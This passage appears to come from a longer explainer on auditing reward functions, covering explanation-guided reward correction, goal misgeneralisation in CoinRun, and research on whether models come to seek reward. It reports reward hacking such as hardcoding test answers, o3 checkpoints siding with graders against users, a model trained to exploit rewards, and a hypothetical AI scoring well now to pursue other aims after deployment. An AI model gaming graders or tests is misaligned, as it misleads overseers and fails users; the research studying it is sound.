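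The researchers note that other readable rewards could fit the same treatment records. The doctor can reject a reward that contradicts his medical knowledge, but his approval of one doesn't show that his colleagues were following it.

### Correcting a reward through its explanations

If a user objects to an explanation, the objection can help train a better reward. In *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein present a framework for this called REVEALE. Their example is a self-driving car trained on data in which drivers stop for people walking dogs, but no dog appears alone. The car could have learned to stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for every object, including a plastic bag, since all four rewards fit the data.

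REVEALE starts with a set of runs that somebody has ranked in pairs, and learns a probability distribution over possible rewards. It then works in rounds:

1. The program selects the most probable reward.
2. For each of several test states, the tester sees the reward and how much each feature contributes to it.
3. The tester approves or rejects each explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester either gives the correct contributions or sees an explanation of another possible reward and picks the better of the two.
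5. The program updates the distribution to fit this feedback and starts the next round, until the tester approves every explanation.

In the example, the tester might ask about a state with a person and a dog. If the car has learned to stop only for people with dogs, the explanation gives little weight to the dog. The tester can reject it and prefer an explanation in which a dog matters on its own. The framework's main attraction is that the tester never needs to see or have thought of a state with an unaccompanied dog.

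The tester needs to know why a state is good or bad and which features should count. In *REVEALE*, an earlier workshop version by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, the tester is the person who supplied the demonstrations and who also identifies the critical states to test. That person may understand the task well and still find it hard to judge a list of numerical contributions.

If a reward is a weighted sum of features, its gradient with respect to those features is the list of weights. A tester who supplies one perfect gradient explanation has therefore specified the whole reward, and no more learning is necessary. This mathematical guarantee has little practical use, because reward learning is meant for cases in which people can't supply the weights.

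Choosing between explanations asks less of the tester. If X₁ is the preferred explanation and X₂ is the other one, the new reward's explanation X must satisfy D(X₁, X) < D(X₂, X), where D measures how different two explanations are. Under idealised conditions, each choice halves the set of possible rewards on average. Removing x% of them then takes this many choices:

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

Seven choices would remove about 99%. The formula assumes that the explanations point in random directions and that the tester always chooses correctly. In the experiments, the program needed 64 choices to reach its best accuracy with weighted sums and 256 with neural rewards.

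The experiments covered five small tasks whose data had built-in gaps or misleading patterns. In LavaLand, for example, no training run includes lava, so the data can't show whether lava is dangerous. For agents trained on the learned reward, the next table gives the average return on the true reward over 60 repeats. The columns for gradients and saliency maps use choices between explanations.

| Task | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Trained on the true reward |
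| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Route planning | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Accuracy stopped improving after 128 ranked runs with weighted sums and 1,024 with neural rewards, because more data from the same source contained the same gaps. Explanations helped because they showed a feature's weight even when the feature never varied in the data. A decision tree fitted to the LavaLand runs couldn't reveal that weight, since a tree can't split on a column that always has the same value.

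The saliency maps used the absolute value of the gradient, so in DogWalk they showed that dogs mattered but not whether the car got a reward or a penalty for hitting them. Feedback on these maps led to a much worse result in that task than no explanations. Gini importance has no sign either, so an engineer who tried to correct a reward from an importance list alone could also get the direction of an effect wrong. LIME shows the direction of each effect, and feedback on LIME explanations did at least as well as feedback on gradients in four of the five tasks.

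Mahmud and colleagues report no human participants. Their results show how much good feedback could improve a reward, but not whether people can provide it. Someone making 64 comparisons between lists of numbers would probably get some wrong, and the version for weighted sums gives zero probability to any reward that conflicts with even one answer. One mistake could therefore permanently rule out the intended reward. The researchers deliberately included faults of a known kind, but they measured how well the corrected agents performed, not how often a tester noticed a problem. Wehner and colleagues' experiment has a similar limitation, because a neural network stood in for a person.

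### Reward models that score text

The reward models used to train chatbots score written responses to prompts. Responses differ in facts, tone, length, politeness and many other ways, so nobody has a short list of features for a tree to split on. An engineer could define some features herself, but the tree would again miss any she left out.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, by Jiang and colleagues, explains a reward model's preference between two responses without fitting a tree. A language model rewrites a response to change one named attribute, such as wordiness or clarity, and the reward model scores the new version. If the preference flips, the rewrite is a counterfactual explanation; otherwise, the reward model is less sensitive to that change. Repeating this over many pairs gives an overall picture of which attributes matter.

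This method resembles LIME in using altered copies, but it has no simple model whose fidelity needs checking. Its weak point is the rewriting, because a language model that shortens an answer may also remove a fact, and the missing fact could be what lowers the score. The user also has to choose the attributes and might not think of the one causing the problem.

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues searched without a list of attributes. They asked for one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is, and had open reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) in their vocabularies as the response. This covers every one-token answer, so no sampling is needed at that length. They found that reward models trained for similar purposes could rank the same words very differently, tended to overvalue common words, and gave low scores to some words for groups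 of people. The framing of the question also affected the ranking.

A reader can recognise some of these faults immediately, such as a low score for the name of a religious or ethnic group. But chatbots seldom answer in one word, and a bias in one-word answers might be weaker or stronger in a full paragraph. The engineer would have to test longer responses to learn how much harm the bias could do.

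Inverse Constitutional AI, a method by Findeis and colleagues, is closer to what Russell and Santos proposed. It fits a short list of written principles to a set of preferences. A language model reads pairs of responses and generates rules that could explain the choices, such as "select the response that is more concise". The program groups similar rules, tests how well each predicts the choices, and keeps the best. The researchers measure fidelity by having a language model follow the final list and counting how many of the original preferences it reproduces.

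An engineer could use the method to explain preferences from either people or a reward model. Findeis and colleagues also tested whether it recovers the rules used to create artificial data. This is a useful check, but it doesn't measure whether readers would recognise a bad rule.

High fidelity can be misleading here because the language model that applies the principles already has preferences. If it reproduces 75% of the choices with the list and 70% without it, the principles add only five percentage points, and much of the explanation still lies in the model's own preferences. An engineer should also test the opposite of each principle. If "select the more concise response" and "select the longer response" reproduce the choices equally well, neither explains them.

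Researchers have also built reward models around sparse autoencoders, which are networks that convert another network's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The reward can then be a weighted sum of those features, so people can read it directly and there is no surrogate to check. But the features have no names, so somebody has to guess a name such as "apology" from the texts that activate each one, then check it on new examples, as with the labels for the tests in an Atari tree.

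Even an accurate explanation may leave a user unsure whether she has found a fault. For example, a reward model may prefer longer responses because the longer responses in its training data answered the question more fully. She could test this by comparing the scores of a complete answer and the same answer padded with repetition. If the padded version scores higher, the preference for length is a fault. If it scores lower, and removing a necessary step from the original also lowers the score, the model may be rewarding completeness, which is probably what she wanted.

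## Whether the reward function shows what the trained agent values

Even if the engineer confirms that her reward model favours complete answers and not just long ones, she doesn't know what a chatbot trained on it will try to do. The designers' intentions, the behaviour that earns reward and the goals the trained agent pursues can all differ.

The designers want the office delivery robot to deliver parcels without harming anything or anyone. The reward function gives +1 for a delivery and −1 for a broken vase, and leaves out the fire door. The desk has always stood at the end of the robot's route, so the trained robot may have learned to carry parcels to that spot rather than to the desk. If so, it will take its parcel to an empty patch of floor when somebody moves the desk.

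A tree fitted to the reward could help the engineer notice that the fire door is missing. It can't help her foresee the problem with the empty patch of floor, because the reward function depends on the parcel reaching the desk.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun, a simple platform game, is the best-known case of this second problem. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes each level as having the character start on the far left and a coin on the far right, with deadly obstacles between them. Only the coin earns a reward, so "reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same reward in every level.

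An engineer could still find out whether the reward function depends on the coin or the right-hand end of the level. She could make up a transition in which the character touches a coin halfway through a level, and check whether the function returns a reward. The agent has no such transition to learn from. If the rule "touch the coin" were replaced with "reach the right-hand end", and the two rules agreed on every move the agent made in training, its rewards would stay the same, and the same random seed would produce exactly the same agent. A correct explanation of the reward function would mention the coin in one case and the right-hand end in the other, but the agent would be the same in both, so she can't use the explanation to predict what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

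Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training agents with the coin at the right-hand end and then placing it at random spots the character could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new environment keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a different goal from the one that earned reward, and so earns little.

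A success rate can overstate how well an agent has learned the intended goal, because a character running to the right hits many coins by accident. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

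Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games:

| What earned reward in training | Change in the test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | Cheese anywhere in the maze | Went to the top right corner |
| Reaching a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line instead | Chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs |
| Opening chests with keys, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Often collected every key before opening the remaining chests |

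In the third game, keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good way to open chests. In the test, half the keys were useless, but the agent still made detours to collect them.

More varied training helps, though the amount needed differs between environments. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. In the maze, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large.

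### What the agent predicts and what it does

The CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts future reward. One might look for the agent's goal in the critic, because training adjusts the actor to do well by the critic's predictions. The reward bars in the earlier strategy game showed such predictions.

Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also made gradient saliency maps of the critic, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. Someone who saw only those maps could easily have concluded that the coin mattered too.

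They then replaced the end wall with one that the character could walk through. The critic's prediction was highest just to the left of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stayed there or come back. But the actor went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The reward depended on the coin and the critic's predictions depended on the wall, but the actor kept moving right. Even a perfect explanation of both the reward function and the critic would have led the engineer to expect the wrong behaviour.

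### The case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that we shouldn't expect reward to become an agent's main goal, though it may become a weaker, secondary one. His argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the environment. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, makes this change for each action once the episode has ended:

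Δθ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the adjustable numbers in the policy network, α is a small step size, and G is the return that followed action a in state s. If a move to the right led to a return of 10, the update makes that move more likely in similar situations, while a return of 0 changes nothing. The return only multiplies the update, and the formula does not require the network to represent reward. After training, the policy normally runs without the reward function.

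Turner gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, and these are probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot cares about tidying and later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would only train it to press buttons. Turner would call the robot a reward optimiser only if it reliably preferred getting reward to finishing the task when it couldn't do both.

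Turner disputes the common argument that training should produce agents that want reward because it keeps the agents with the highest rewards. He argues that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it, and that selecting for reward equally selects for anything that always comes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in a game, agents that seek red objects score as well as agents that seek reward.

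This reply shows that reward-seeking isn't guaranteed, but not that it is unlikely. If several kinds of agent earn the same reward, the kind that training produces must depend on something else, such as how easily the network can represent each goal.

The CoinRun results support Turner's view, though less directly than they first seem to. An agent that values reward could also run past the coin if it wrongly predicted where reward comes from. The trained agent's walk through the end wall is better evidence, because the actor left the place where its own critic predicted the most reward. But these networks learned only from game frames, which gave them little chance to form a concept of reward or of a trainer.

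Language models are a harder case for Turner's view, because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins. He says he had not yet analysed this case. It could differ even on his own account, since he accepts that when an agent already makes some choices for the sake of reward, receiving the reward will strengthen that reasoning.

### The case that capable agents come to pursue reward

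*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post from December 2025, compares possible motivations by how much an AI with each one would cause training to keep and strengthen it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains in its version of the post that this can be easier than predicting individual actions. For example, a capable AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would have a reason to score well now, so that people would deploy it and it could make paperclips later.

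An AI that simply wants reward does not need such a plan. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) argues that wanting reward is a simple goal that works across many training tasks without extra steps of reasoning. A model trained on coding, mathematics and essays could learn a separate aim for each, or it could learn one aim, getting reward, that covers all three.

The agent's exact goal still matters. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where engineers record its rewards. If it edits the file but training uses another copy of the number, the edit won't increase the reward used in training, so training won't reinforce the editing.

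The behavioral selection model has the same difficulty as Turner's example of the red object, because reward-seekers, paperclip-seekers and agents with a collection of useful habits can all do well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that AIs that behave almost identically in training can produce radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on their motivations. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

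Cheating also doesn't settle whether the reward function shows what a trained agent values. Suppose engineers reward a model for passing tests, and it writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem. An explanation of the reward would show the fault, which is that the reward depends on passed tests rather than working code. But the model might have learned to pass tests, to satisfy whoever grades it, or just to use a trick that worked before.

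*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents to make it believe that the grader rewards something users or developers don't want. They then measure how often the model does what each party prefers. For example, one copy of a model could learn that the grader rewards comments in code, and another that it penalizes them. If only the first copy starts adding comments against the user's wishes, its belief about the grader is the likely cause, because a fixed coding habit would show up in both copies.

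The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during reinforcement learning. In coding and alignment tasks, these versions often sided with the grader over users or developers, and they did so more as training went on. They came from a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how often the released o3 would do the same.

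A second experiment measured the effect of rewarding unintended behaviour by comparing the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to exploit its rewards. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour in the grader's favour by an average of 33% in the original model and 86% in the trained version. This training apparently made the model more responsive to graders in general, as well as teaching it particular exploits.

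This is the strongest evidence here against applying Turner's conclusion to language models, but it doesn't show that they are reward optimisers in his sense. A model might follow the grader because it treats the grader's preferences as the best guide to what the task requires, or because high scores serve some other aim. The ordinary model's 33% also shows that a model can sometimes defer to graders without being trained on exploits. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes the misalignment of current models as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a set of motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluation.

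### Inferring the goal from behaviour

If the reward function doesn't show what an agent pursues, the engineer can study the agent's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a person's reward function from demonstrations, but it can also be applied to the behavior of a trained agent. Different reward functions can still explain the same behavior, so it matters a great deal which situations the agent is observed in.

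Suppose an observer starts out thinking that "coin" and "right" are equally likely goals for a CoinRun agent. Both goals predict the same behaviour on the training levels, so even a million of those levels would leave the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose also that when the coin is moved, an agent that wants the coin misses it in 5% of levels and an agent that wants to go right misses it in 45%. One missed coin then raises the odds of "right" to 9 to 1, and a second raises them to 81 to 1. If the agent had collected the first moved coin instead, that would have been much weaker evidence, with odds of only 95 to 55 for "coin".

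Langosco and colleagues used similar reasoning to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability. In a small grid world, they calculated the probability that an agent was heading for some square rather than following a rule with no goal. The probability was 0.9999 when an agent went to the place where its goal used to be, and about 0.07 when an agent got stuck because its starting point had moved. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

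Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, using a known toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward from text. They represented it as a weighted sum of a model's internal features and trained it to score non-toxic text above toxic text. The loss was −x if the order was right and −2x if it was wrong, where x is the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's score.

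The recovered rewards classified text as toxic or non-toxic with accuracies of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one. The researchers also used them to train new models, and measured the share of toxic responses to a set of prompts:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
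| 410 million parameters | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The smaller model's result is more informative because the original reward barely changed the larger model. A bigger problem is that the researchers chose non-toxic examples to represent the trained model and toxic ones to represent the model before training. A classifier fitted to these pairs would probably learn to detect toxicity even if the trained model's real objective were something else. An auditor who doesn't know the objective also can't use it to sort the examples.

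Joselowitz and colleagues also found several recovered reward functions that classified text about equally well. Some gave large penalties to toxic text, and others gave large rewards to non-toxic text. They see this variety as useful because it offers several interpretations to choose from, but for an audit it is mostly a reason not to trust any one of them.

### Measuring the uncertainty

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards instead of choosing one. For each prompt, the method pairs a response from the trained model with one from the model before training, and updates the distribution using the Bradley–Terry model. For toxicity, the average reward under this distribution picked out the trained model's response in 75.2% of pairs with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, and in 77.3% with one of 8 billion.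 For helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

When the researchers processed the data in five rounds instead of one, the distribution became much narrower, but accuracy stayed about the same. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive together or in parts, so the narrowing must come from extra data or from the approximation they used. It doesn't by itself show that the reward is correct. Training new models with the rewards was a better test. A model trained with the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", whereas rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original reward did.

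Bou and colleagues also use the uncertainty to look for shortcuts. When they added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward ranked a marked example above an unmarked one 86% to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier applied to the output managed only 55% to 58%. But the reward is a weighted sum of features φᵢ, with independent uncertainty σᵢ² in each weight, so its variance is:

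Var(R) = Σ σᵢ² φᵢ²

The researchers had rescaled the features so that the average training text was at 0. The variance therefore roughly measures how unusual a text is, and its correlation with a standard measure of distance from the training data was 0.989. A keyword added for the test stands out by this measure, but a keyword that appeared throughout training might not, and that is the kind the model could have learned to rely on.

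### Testing the methods on known objectives

An engineer can check a method for finding objectives by running it on models whose training objective she knows. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, did this with five known reward models. They assume that training makes a response more likely in proportion to exp(R/β), where β controls how far the model may move from its original behaviour. The reward can then be written as:

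R = β log(probability after training / probability before training) + a constant for each prompt

If a response's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the log term is log 3, or about 1.10, and if it falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the term is about −1.10. In practice, Beigi and colleagues train a classifier to pick the trained model's response out of five, where the other four come from the original model, and use the classifier's scores as the reward.

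The inferred rewards ranked responses much as the known rewards did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. New models trained on the inferred rewards were almost as good as the originals, winning 45.8% to 49.2% of direct comparisons with them. These results are good, but they only show that the method recovers a reward when training has made behaviour follow it. The formula gives a "reward" for any change in behaviour, whether or not the model pursues a goal. For the CoinRun agent on its training levels, the result would be as ambiguous as before.

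Beigi and colleagues then use a sparse autoencoder to divide the inferred reward into features and look for those that are unusually strong in responses known to exploit the original reward. In a test of bias towards long answers, they found 22 such features, which they grouped as elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. Across three kinds of exploit, the total contribution of the suspicious features was higher for an exploiting response than for an ordinary one 86% to 91% of the time. However, the search needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the exploit, so somebody must already have noticed it.

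The experiment with gpt-oss-120b has a similar limit. The researchers had trained the model to exploit rewards and then tested whether it responded to graders, so they knew what to look for. A blind audit is a harder test, because one team trains an objective into a model and another team has to find it without being told what it is.

### How knowledge of the reward helps

Knowing the training reward helps the engineer find the cause of bad behaviour. She can measure how much reward the agent earns while it misbehaves in a test. If it earns a lot, the reward function is at fault, as it was when the simulated arm learned to spin. If it earns little, the agent has learned the wrong goal or lacks the ability to reach the right one. Training on more varied levels helped the CoinRun agent, and rewriting its reward function wouldn't have. More training on the same learned reward would only have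 made the arm better at spinning.

She can also use the surrogate tree to choose tests. When two columns match, the tree uses only one and masks the other. If she removes the column for touching the coin and refits the tree to the training levels, the new tree will predict the rewards equally well from the column for reaching the right-hand end. Any column that can replace the original in this way represents a goal the agent might have learned, and she can test for it with a level in which the two columns differ. This method would miss a goal such as collecting keys, which never earned a reward, so she would also have to look for events that usually come shortly before a reward.

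How much weight the engineer should give to a fault in the reward function depends on the kind of agent. Suppose the delivery robot gets +1 for entering the desk's square, with or without a parcel, but carried a parcel on every training run. A robot that learned only from those runs has never earned reward by arriving without a parcel, and may go on delivering parcels for years. A robot that pursues reward and knows the rule could leave the parcel behind as soon as that became the quicker way to score. The engineer can check the training records to see whether the robot ever earned reward through the fault, but if the robot understands how its trainers score it, finding no such case is not enough to rule out later exploitation of the fault.
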